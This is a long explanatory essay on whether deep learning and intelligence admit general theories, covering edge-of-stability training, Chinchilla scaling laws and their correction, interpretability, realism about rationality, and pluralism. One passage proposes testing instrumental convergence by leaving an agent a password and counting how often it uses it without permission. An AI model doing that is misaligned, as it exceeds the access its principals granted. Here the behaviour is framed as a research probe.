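Networks learn by gradient descent. One can picture a network's error, or loss, as the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights. Gradient descent finds the slope and takes a step downhill. The length of the step is the slope multiplied by a number called the step size, η (eta).

The simplest landscape is a valley with the shape ½ax². Its lowest point is at x = 0, and a is its curvature, which measures how quickly the slope gets steeper. The slope at x is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives:

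new x = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Every step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. If a is less than 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks towards zero. If a is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1. Each step then overshoots the bottom and lands higher up the opposite side, so gradient descent diverges.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a curvature of 20. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.09 × 20, or −0.8, and after 20 steps x is about 1 per cent of its original size. With a step size of 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and after 20 steps x is 38 times its original size.

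A real network's loss landscape curves differently in each direction and is not exactly quadratic. But it is approximately quadratic near any point, so the algebra suggests that training will become unstable if the largest curvature, called the sharpness, exceeds 2/η. A cautious engineer would choose a step size small enough to prevent this.

Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of networks while training them to recognise small pictures. The sharpness rose to 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. When η was 0.01, it rose to about 200. At first, the network then did what the algebra predicts, swinging back and forth along the sharpest direction in larger and larger movements. The loss jumped after about 215 steps, but it soon began to fall again, unevenly, and kept falling over the long run.

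They also changed the step size during training. A network whose step size was 2/200 had settled at a sharpness of about 200. When they cut the step size to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise and levelled off near 300. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed one thing and got the result the law predicts.

An invented example shows how training can recover when the curvature gets too high. Suppose the loss is ½yx² − ry, where y is the curvature in the x direction and r is a small positive number. The term −ry makes y tend to rise. One gradient descent step with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηy and adds η(r − ½x²) to y. While y is below 2/η, x shrinks and y rises. Once y passes 2/η, x swings more widely. When these swings make ½x² larger than r, they push the curvature y back down.

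Simon and colleagues credit Damian and others (2022) with a general version of this explanation. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function that behaves the same way and proved why its training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. In both cases the mathematics came after the observation. The older theory gave the correct threshold but did not predict what would happen beyond it. Staying below the threshold would also have slowed training. In one of Cohen and colleagues' comparisons, training took 3,700 steps at a step size that was always stable and 1,000 at a larger one.

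Cohen and colleagues found this law using all the training examples to calculate each step, but engineers normally use a small random batch. With random batches, the step size still affects the sharpness, but the sharpness does not settle at any fixed value. No one has explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

### Scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 means p was typically about 14 per cent.

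A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the network's size, data or computation. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. They attributed part of the difference to the schedule of step sizes in the 2020 experiments, which was the same for short and long training runs and made the short runs look worse than necessary.

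Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

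They tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. An earlier model, Gopher, had used roughly the same computation, but with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

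Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The published formula did not fit these results. It also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20, a figure that Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods supported.

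There were two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants, as a member of the team later confirmed. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the third term by about 13 per cent for a typical training run. With corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658), the formula's optimum is about 20 tokens per parameter.

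| Constants | Model | Loss of a perfect predictor | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Published in 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Corrected in 2024 | Gopher | 1.82 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Corrected in 2024 | Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

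The two sets of constants give almost the same total loss but divide it differently. With the published constants, Chinchilla's loss could still fall by about 0.25 before matching a perfect predictor's, compared with only about 0.16 with the corrected ones. So a formula can predict the loss fairly well and still give a misleading estimate of how much improvement is left.

Researchers have since confirmed some parts of the law and weakened others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice about how to divide computation held up well under deliberate changes to the original analysis. The formula also fits diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports similar exponents for these models, but their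 best division of computation uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends.

The formula has done worse at predicting the loss itself. Researchers usually want to fit it to small training runs and then predict a large one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that this worked poorly, and that the errors grew with the gap in computation between the small runs and the large ones. A rival formula in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of the error of Chinchilla's when predicting the loss of larger networks in one big set of runs, and less than half when predicting the effect of more text. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in how researchers fit the curves can change their conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

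Scaling laws therefore resemble Hooke's law more than a theorem, and only further experiments can show where they stop holding.

### Explaining an exponent

A scaling law would be more trustworthy outside the range where it was measured if someone could explain its exponents. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains them for one case, where only the amount of text limits the network's performance.

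The argument uses two measurements of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. At a distance of n tokens, the correlation is roughly proportional to n^(−c). The second is how much a predictor gains from seeing more of the preceding text. After n tokens of context, the uncertainty that more context could still remove is roughly proportional to n^(−g).

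A network trained on P tokens can only learn from correlations that are larger than chance variation, which is proportional to 1/√P. It can therefore use context up to the distance n at which n^(−c) equals P^(−1/2), so this distance grows as P^(1/(2c)). If the network quickly learns everything within that distance, its remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the distance raised to the power −g, and therefore to P^(−g/(2c)).

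For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, c is 0.88 and g is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.325 / (2 × 0.88), or 0.185. Ten times as much text should reduce the avoidable loss by about 35 per cent. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on both collections, the losses fell at rates consistent with these predictions, which used no constants fitted to the learning curves.

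Learning mechanics needs results like this, but this one isn't a complete derivation. Cagnetta and colleagues measured c and g but did not explain why language has those values. They needed trained networks to estimate g, though the estimates were similar across network designs. They expect the assumption of quick learning to fail for shallow networks. Their networks used only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas the largest commercial models can take in more than 100,000.

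### The biology of a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the inside of a trained network to learn how it works out an answer, which a formula for loss does not describe. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent something, and for circuits, which combine features into new ones. Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics.

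Clock arithmetic is a simple case. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Networks trained on sums of this type learn "Fourier features", which represent each number as an angle on a circle. If every hour is 30 degrees, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network can combine the angles by using a rule from trigonometry:

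cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

For 270 and 150 degrees, this gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. The network learns to use circles during training, without anyone programming it to, and researchers find them afterwards by examining its weights and activity. They can test the explanation by altering the features and checking whether the answers change as expected.

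Interpretability researchers have also found "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. Theorists have since built mathematical models of how induction heads form during training.

This method can address questions that scaling laws cannot. Newell and Simon's hypothesis about symbols, for instance, depends on what happens inside an intelligent system. An angle that represents a number might count as a symbol under their broad definition, though it is very different from the expressions in their own programs.

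Mechanistic interpretability has not produced laws comparable to 2/η. Simon and colleagues describe it as still largely qualitative, because a person usually has to judge what a feature means. Its researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space, and that features and circuits occupy particular parts of the network. They also often assume that only a few of these matter for any one input, and that networks build complex computations from simpler parts. If these assumptions fail, a tidy explanation may leave out much of what the network does. Researchers also haven't agreed on what a mechanistic description is. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will show when the assumptions hold and why particular circuits form.

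### Replies to sceptics

Able people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one, which is a reason to doubt that one is possible. Simon and colleagues reply that today's successful networks are fairly recent, that researchers can now test ideas on them quickly, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This fairly answers the claim that a theory would have appeared by now, but it does not show that one will be found.

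Another doubt is that the networks theorists understand are much simpler than large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models will take a long time, but they expect partial theories to be useful in the meantime, as the rules for choosing step sizes already are. Some critics say the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. Cagnetta and colleagues' work supports this answer, since its prediction combines facts about text with an assumption about how networks learn.

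Some people think the effort is pointless because AI systems will work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to stay involved, and argue that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves. The second point is stronger because it does not depend on a forecast of AI capabilities.

### Training error and intelligence

A more serious objection for the study of intelligence is that these laws describe training error. The derivation of 2/η does not depend on what a network is learning, or on whether anyone would call the result intelligent. Scaling laws come closer to describing intelligence, because a model often needs knowledge or reasoning to predict text well. But loss is an average over all tokens, and some of the abilities people care about affect the prediction of very few tokens.

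A model could learn a whole ability while its average loss hardly changed. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model learns arithmetic, raising the probability it gives to the right answer from 1 to 99 per cent. The loss on those tokens, −ln(p), falls from 4.61 to 0.01, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 4.6 / 10,000, or 0.00046. That is less than a hundredth of the difference in loss that the 2022 formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla.

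Hoffmann and colleagues' results connect loss with performance. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on the MMLU benchmark, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher, but their formula did not predict that score. Researchers need a second law to predict test scores from loss, and then some reason to think that the test measures intelligence. The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from test scores, so it does not require the second law, but it still requires a reason to think that the tests measure intelligence.

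Developers also consider the cost of running a model, not just its loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may train a smaller model on far more text, because it will be cheaper to run.

Simon and colleagues accept much of this objection. They think researchers can study networks at the level of physics, biology or psychology, where psychology includes a model's abilities, personality and goals. Learning mechanics is the farthest from psychology, and mechanistic interpretability is in between. On this view, the laws describe how networks learn, and they would matter to a theory of intelligence as chemistry matters to a theory of life.

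How much scaling laws matter depends partly on what one means by intelligence. If intelligence includes accurate prediction, as Chen holds, a language model's loss directly measures part of its intelligence, though only for text. The loss is at best an indirect sign if intelligence is mainly about acting well in new situations. Scaling laws cannot be used to determine which view is right, and people who accept the same curves disagree about whether they are evidence of general intelligence.

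### A common mathematical language

Most experiments in learning mechanics are on artificial networks, so the laws they yield may not apply to animals or people. Abbas, Alharthi and colleagues have a broader aim in *Mathematics of Intelligences*, a white paper from an autumn 2024 programme at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles. The programme brought mathematicians together with researchers on animals, people, groups and machines. Abbas and colleagues write that these fields have collected a lot of data and built impressive models, but remain largely disconnected, partly because they lack a common language. They think mathematics is the most promising candidate.

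They look for abilities that bees, people and language models might share, such as memory, planning and search, and for mathematics that describes the same ability in each. They deliberately use the plural in their title because they do not assume that intelligence is one thing, or that humans are the standard for it.

One of their examples is a bear eating berries. The longer it stays at a bush, the harder the remaining berries are to find, but walking to another bush takes time. According to the marginal value theorem, the best moment to leave is when the bear's current rate of eating falls to the average rate it can achieve overall, including walking time.

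Suppose that a bear finds 100t/(t + 4) berries in t minutes at a bush, and that the next bush is 9 minutes away. To eat the most berries per minute, the bear should stay for 6 minutes. It then eats 60 berries every 15 minutes, or 4 a minute, and when it leaves, it is finding berries at exactly that rate. If the next bush were only 1 minute away, it should leave after 2 minutes.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off may explain how people search their memories. Someone asked to list animals might name several pets, then switch to farm animals when no more pets come to mind quickly. Psychologists can test this by checking whether people switch at the point given by the theorem.

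If they do, bears and people face the same kind of problem and solve it about equally well. But they may solve it in different ways, since the same pattern can have different causes, as with the g factor. The bear might leave after a fixed number of minutes without finding a berry, while the person might judge how hard it has become to think of another pet.

Abbas and colleagues address this difficulty with a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the questions of what problem a system solves, what procedure it uses, and how its nerve cells or circuits carry out that procedure. The theorem covers only the first question. Marr thought a complete explanation had to answer all three, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a formal mathematical account of how the answers constrain one another. Researchers would need something like this to calculate from a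 bear's brain when the bear will leave a bush, or from a network's weights which problems the network can solve.

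## Is intelligence simple enough to have a general theory?

David Marr, whose three questions Abbas and colleagues borrow, doubted that every mental ability has a neat mathematical theory. In *Artificial Intelligence—A Personal View* (1977), he divided the problems that brains and computers solve into two types.

A problem has a Type 1 theory if someone can say what has to be computed, and why, without describing a particular method. Marr's example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. A computer can calculate it step by step, while an optical device can do it all at once with light. Both produce the same result, so the theory does not have to describe either method.

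A problem has a Type 2 theory if many processes solve it together and the simplest description is an account of how they interact. Marr suggested protein folding as an example. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape as its own parts and the surrounding fluid push and pull on it. Only a few of these forces matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and which ones matter keeps changing. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, so it will fail if most of them matter at some stage.

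In 2020 AlphaFold, a neural network built by DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It fits Marr's description of a Type 2 theory well. AlphaFold has millions of adjustable numbers, and biologists trust it because its predictions are usually right, not because anyone can state a compact theory of folding. Marr thought a Type 2 theory was interesting only if it worked. But AlphaFold's success does not prove that no compact theory exists, and Marr warned that failing to find one never proves it either.

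Marr thought that someone who writes a huge program for a problem that has a compact theory may bury the theory under programming details, while someone who insists on a compact theory may miss what is really happening. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if they differ in certain simple statistics, such as how often pairs of points have the same brightness. Julesz then found textures that differ in this way and still look the same. Marr concluded that the true explanation was probably a collection of rather messy processes, some of which favour vertical or horizontal lines for no obvious reason. He suspected that English grammar might be like this too.

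Marr saw the two types as ends of a spectrum, and his own theory of vision contained some of each. Later writers have asked where intelligence as a whole belongs on this spectrum.

### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute that followed. He compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness.

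Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity. If a 1,000-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary car of the same mass and the two lock together, they will move off at 5 metres per second, whatever their make or colour.

Fitness is roughly how successfully an organism reproduces, and biologists cannot calculate it from a few basic traits. A green beetle may be safe in grass but easy to see on sand. Its fitness also depends on its predators, its diseases, the climate and the rest of its body. Ngo argued that biologists lack an equation for fitness because a complete one would have to describe nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings, not because they have overlooked it.

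A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks intelligence is more like momentum, and so finds it natural to look for a simple framework that describes all intelligence, or for an ideal theory of how to make decisions. Ngo did not accept AIXI as such a framework, for the same reason that he did not consider physics a simple description of biology. The laws of physics apply to every atom in a beetle, but a biologist doesn't learn from them why the beetle is green.

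Ngo placed intelligence nearer to fitness because every known example of it is messy, including human and animal brains and neural networks. He granted that people can do many things their ancestors never did, which suggests some general principle. But animals can also thrive in habitats that are new to them, and nobody concludes that fitness has a simple formula. Ngo offered these points only to explain his intuition. His comparison clarifies the question, but it is not evidence that intelligence resembles fitness.

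In a review of Ngo's essay, Abram Demski, who co-wrote "Embedded Agency", denied that this was the real disagreement. He too thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but he still wanted a theory of it. Fitness may be hard to calculate, but it is central to the theory of evolution, which explains a great deal. Suppose half the beetles in a population are green and half are brown, each green beetle leaves three surviving offspring and each brown one leaves one, and offspring have their parents' colour. The next generation will be 75 per cent green, and the one after that 90 per cent. This calculation is exact, but it requires counting the offspring first. Demski hoped for a theory of agents that would be useful in the same way.

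Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the dispute was about how precise such a theory could be. Engineers build search engines out of software, which depends on programming languages, which depend on electronic circuits called logic gates. They can ignore the gates because the gates do almost exactly what theory predicts. A hypothetical five-layer system works 59 per cent of the time if each layer works as expected 90 per cent of the time, and 99.95 per cent of the time if each layer works 99.99 per cent of the time.

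*Something like realism about rationality* summarises Shah as arguing that people can rarely use an imprecise theory to build anything two or more levels above it, that real AI systems are at least two levels above the mathematics of agents, and that this mathematics will always be imprecise.

Demski replied that safety does not require predicting everything accurately. Computer security experts cannot predict what an attacker will do, so they look for an argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. But the assumptions have to be true of the system that engineers build, and Shah doubted that anyone could even state them for such a system, let alone be confident in them.

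As the wiki page points out, Ngo doubted that a precise theory existed, while Shah doubted that finding one would help make AI safe.

### Is there a perfect form of intelligence?

In 2020 Ngo restated his view in reply to Demski. He now accepted that intelligence might follow laws, much as voltage, current and resistance do. People worked out those laws before they knew that current is a flow of electrons. But he doubted that intelligence stays well defined as it increases without limit. In this version, realism about rationality is the belief that there is such a thing as perfect rationality and that researchers can learn about real agents by studying it.

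Ngo did not think "perfect fitness" made sense. Imagining an organism that lives forever and has endless offspring would probably not lead a biologist to discover evolution. Ngo suggested that researchers would learn more by studying intelligence as it actually works.

This version of the claim is easier to test. AIXI is the best-known account of perfect intelligence, and Leike and Hutter proved that its behavior and score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. Unless someone finds a good reason to prefer one machine, there are many "perfect" agents that behave quite differently, and it is unclear which one a real agent is supposed to resemble. This supports Ngo's doubt but does not count against bounded optimality, which concerns the best program on a particular machine and does not involve taking intelligence to a limit.

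Demski partly agreed that his field might have paid too much attention to the limit. He described the work on embedded agency as an attempt to take the idea of perfect rationality apart and fit it into the physical world. He also defended starting from an ideal. Probability theory, for example, began with idealised games of chance and now has many other uses.

Ngo has since changed his mind. In 2025, he wrote in the discussion below *Agent foundations* that his view was now very close to the one he had criticised, although he would have to reread his essay to know exactly how close. He thought researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He also endorsed another reader's description of a broad field of study that already includes Turing's work on computation, Darwin's on evolution and Noam Chomsky's on syntax, and he wanted to add game theory. This field sounds more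 like a family of theories than a single equation for intelligence. His comment did not explain why he changed his mind, so it adds no evidence for either side.

### Evidence from brains and computers

*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) had already collected evidence on a similar question. It called intelligence "intelligible" to the extent that efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics. At one extreme it put John McCarthy, an organiser of the Dartmouth project, who had joked that human-level AI might need 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project. At the other were psychologists who compare the mind to a Swiss army knife, with a separate tool for each job.

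Some of their evidence is mathematical. With unlimited data and computing power, a program of at most 100 lines can learn to predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable predictor. This shows that learning has some simple structure, but it doesn't show that a practical learner can be simple.

The "no free lunch" theorems suggest a limit on such a theory. Suppose that a program has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next two. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely, every guess will get one digit right on average. A learner can beat chance only where some patterns are more common than others. Salamon and colleagues concluded that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share some regularity. A general theory of intelligence would then be partly a theory of the world, and researchers would have to study the world to complete it.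 Cagnetta and colleagues did this on a small scale when they used statistics measured from text to predict how quickly a network learns.

Salamon and colleagues also looked at animals. Evolution should be able to increase intelligence by adding more of the same brain tissue if intelligence depends on a few general principles, but not by much if it depends on thousands of special tricks, just as no simple edit to the first half of a telephone directory will produce the numbers in the second half. They cite studies that found correlations between brain size and intelligence among people, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it is not very hard for evolution to find.

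Other observations count against simple principles. People are excellent at seeing and navigating but poor at long mental arithmetic, as one would expect if the brain consisted largely of special-purpose tools. Human culture has advanced through general methods such as science, but also through many particular inventions such as potato farming and plastics. Salamon and colleagues thought the evidence weakly favoured simple principles and called it extremely preliminary. Brain size is weaker evidence for simple principles than it first appears, because a larger brain could also hold more special-purpose tools.

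Developers have since improved language models largely by making similar networks bigger and training them on more text. This progress counts both for and against a general theory of intelligence. By the reasoning about brain tissue, it is evidence for simple principles. But Salamon and colleagues also wrote that if human-level AI came from a gradual increase in hardware rather than a conceptual breakthrough, this would suggest that intelligence was less intelligible.

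The conflict goes away if one separates how a system learns from what it learns. Gradient descent is a very short rule, but the network it produces may contain billions of weights that nobody knows how to summarise. Similarly, natural selection is a short principle, but a full description of a beetle would be enormous. In Marr's terms, learning might have a Type 1 theory even if most of what a system learns has only a Type 2 theory. Salamon and colleagues' measure and Ngo's choice between momentum and fitness both combine these two possibilities.

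### Could theorists find it without experiments?

If there is a compact theory of agents, perhaps someone can find it by thinking. Altair argued in August 2025 that agent foundations needs theorems more than experiments, partly because people already have enough information from spending their whole lives among agents. Chemists, by contrast, need experiments to find the right laws of matter, because everyday experience is compatible with countless possible ones.

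Altair's main comparison is with computability theory, the study of what a computer can and cannot calculate. On this account, Archimedes could not have developed the theory, because nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine. But people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have developed it without knowing anything about transistors. Researchers also developed much of the theory of quantum computing before building the machines.

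One reader of the essay pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics. David Hilbert had asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of logic are provable. This weakens the comparison, because Turing started with a precise problem and could tell when he had solved it, while researchers in agent foundations are still looking for a precise problem to solve.

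History also supports the objection that computation is an exception. In the 1930s several mathematicians defined computation in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. This was a strong sign that they had found something real. Definitions of intelligence, such as Ng's and Legg and Hutter's, have not converged like this. They may in future, but until they do, we can infer little about the chances of agent foundations from the success of computability theory.

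Even the theory of computation needs checking before anyone relies on it. One critic in the discussion noted that an algorithm can count as fast in theory and still be useless. For example, if an algorithm takes 10³⁰ steps for each item of data, its running time grows only in proportion to the amount of data, but it would not finish within a human lifetime.

Another reader answered the complaint that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything by saying that the successes of pure thought have been valuable enough to justify many failures. This is a good reason not to rule out the method just because it usually fails. But a failed experiment generally shows the experimenter that something was wrong, whereas a theorem about the wrong concept is still true, and the mathematician can't tell from its proof that it doesn't apply.

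Researchers can also begin with a surprising measurement. Under Kleiber's law, for example, an animal's energy use rises roughly as its mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another needs only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived the law from the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that carry supplies around the body. They used a lot of mathematics, but they knew what to explain because biologists had measured it first.

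The most serious objection is still that the theory does not address humans or current AI models. The critic wanted research in agent foundations to establish in which respects people and models behave like agents and in which they do not. Another reader compared the field to string theory, a physics theory that is very hard to test because its distinctive effects appear at energies far beyond what any laboratory can reach.

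Altair replied that critics had taken the essay too literally, and that someone who does not run experiments now may still worry constantly about whether an assumption matches reality. Altair planned to look for applications once there was a theory that made strong claims, and aimed to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work, Altair had no such theory and thought it might take a few more years.

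This reply removes much of the disagreement, because both sides now accept that the theory must eventually be tested. A new field can also reasonably be given some time to find its concepts. But without any test along the way, outsiders cannot tell whether the field is progressing slowly or not at all.

### Do today's agents show the behaviour?

Altair's premise that existing models do not show the behaviour in question is itself an observation from 2025. By 2026, developers were routinely using language models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer.

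Researchers could check the premise using one of Altair's examples, instrumental convergence, which is the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as money, computing power or access to other systems. Altair wants to know what fraction of AI systems will show it. A researcher could give an agent a hundred unrelated tasks, leave a password where the agent can find it, and count how often the agent uses it without permission. If the agent did so often, and more often when the password would help with the task, it would show a mild form of instrumental convergence.

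A result like that would not show what a far more capable agent would do, and Altair is right that nobody should build a dangerous one to find out. The premise is still reasonable for agents that people could not stop, but it is no longer safe to assume that it holds for all existing AI systems, because goal-directed behaviour comes in degrees and today's agents have some of it. A theorist who thinks the theory applies only above a certain level of ability should say what that level is and why the theory does not apply below it.

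### One intelligence or many?

Papert doubted that intelligence has a single mechanism, which raises the further question of whether it is one thing at all. In his *Daedalus* essay "One AI or Many?", he directed these doubts at both those who wrote rule-based programs and those who built neural networks. He expected to learn more from the differences between kinds of knowledge.

Papert and Marvin Minsky had taken this approach in their 1969 book on perceptrons, which are very simple neural networks. Instead of asking whether perceptrons were good, they asked which tasks they were good for. Take a one-layer network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights a and b, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold t. No choice of weights will make it say correctly whether the two inputs are different:

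- It must answer "no" to 0 and 0, so t cannot be less than 0.
- It must answer "yes" to 1 and 0 and to 0 and 1, so a and b must each be greater than t.
- Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least as large as t, so it will also answer "yes" to 1 and 1, which is wrong.

A network with an extra layer can learn this task, although the one Papert describes needed 2,232 rounds of training. He and Minsky also found that a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a figure is in one piece. Although they had set out to study a machine, they developed a mathematical theory of tasks.

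Papert then warned that the newer networks had succeeded only on toy problems and would probably do badly on problems of realistic size. His theorems about what perceptrons cannot do are still true, but he had no such proof for networks with many layers, which kept improving as they grew.

Oldenburg and colleagues describe the modern form of this disagreement. In their account, realists expect scientists to discover the single process behind all intelligence and to rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists think ranking different kinds of intelligence against one another is impossible or meaningless.

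Pluralists use desert ants as one example. The desert has few landmarks, so an ant keeps track of how far it has walked and in which direction. If it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it can return to its nest in a straight line of 50 metres. This method would work badly in a forest, where obstacles block the way and landmarks are everywhere. Pluralists infer that no way of navigating is best in general, and that each is good only for particular animals in particular places.

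A realist can answer that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem, which is to find a good route with incomplete information. Pluralists reply that this problem exists only in the mind of the observer, who projects human goals onto the ant. But the observer's description leads to testable predictions. If someone carries an ant 10 metres east just before it heads home, it should walk to a point 10 metres east of its nest, and displaced desert ants do make this kind of mistake. The description therefore captures something about the ant and not just about the observer. This does not show that ants and people share an algorithm, or that one number could rank them.

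Octopuses pose a different challenge because much of their nervous system is in their arms, which can act partly on their own. Pluralists take this to show that intelligence belongs to a whole body in its environment, and that nobody can extract an "intelligence algorithm" from it. This is a good argument against the view that intelligence needs a central controller, but a much weaker one against Legg and Hutter, whose definition scores an agent by the rewards it earns, wherever in its body the processing takes place.

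Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every species that has survived is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to study other properties, such as how dangerous one system is to another. This may be good advice, but the result would not be a theory of intelligence.

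### Two readings of the same curves

Realists and pluralists also disagree about scaling. Language models improved at many different tasks as developers made them larger. Realists see this as evidence of a single general ability. Oldenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and others, who described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Pluralists reply that a large enough collection of text contains patterns useful for many kinds of test, so a model can improve at all of them without any general ability. Melanie Mitchell criticises claims like the one about GPT-4, quoting the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

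Sometimes a model seems to gain an ability suddenly as it gets larger. Realists may call this a real leap in reasoning, while pluralists point out that the scoring can create it. Suppose that a test requires a ten-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others, steady progress on single digits looks like a leap on the test:

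| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

The pluralists are right that the score can jump without a jump in ability. But this calculation does not show that the ability is narrow, because a general ability could also grow smoothly and produce the same jump on this test.

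Oldenburg and colleagues think such disagreements are partly philosophical and that more data cannot settle them all. But some data would help, such as tests of whether practice in one skill improves others. Pluralists who rely on examples of what models cannot do take a risk, because a later model may be able to do it.

### Two separate questions

Whether intelligence is one thing or many is a separate question from whether to study it through definitions or observation. Realism can seem to go with the formal view, and pluralism with the empirical view, because AIXI is both a mathematical ideal and a claim about one universal intelligence. But Oldenburg and colleagues note that pluralists can accept one mathematical model of an ant and another of a person, and deny only that a single framework could replace both.

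All four combinations have defenders:

| | Mainly definitions and proofs | Mainly observation and experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One intelligence | Legg and Hutter define a single measure for every agent. | Newell and Simon propose that all general intelligence depends on symbol systems, and look for evidence in programs and people. |
| Many kinds | Papert and Minsky prove which tasks suit one type of machine and which do not. | Biologists study particular abilities, such as the memory of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds and finds them again. |

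Papert fits his position less exactly than the others do theirs, because he and Minsky defined machines and tasks precisely but did not define intelligence. People can also combine the positions. Oldenburg and colleagues describe a researcher who believes in one universal process but tests each ability separately because no universal test is practical yet.

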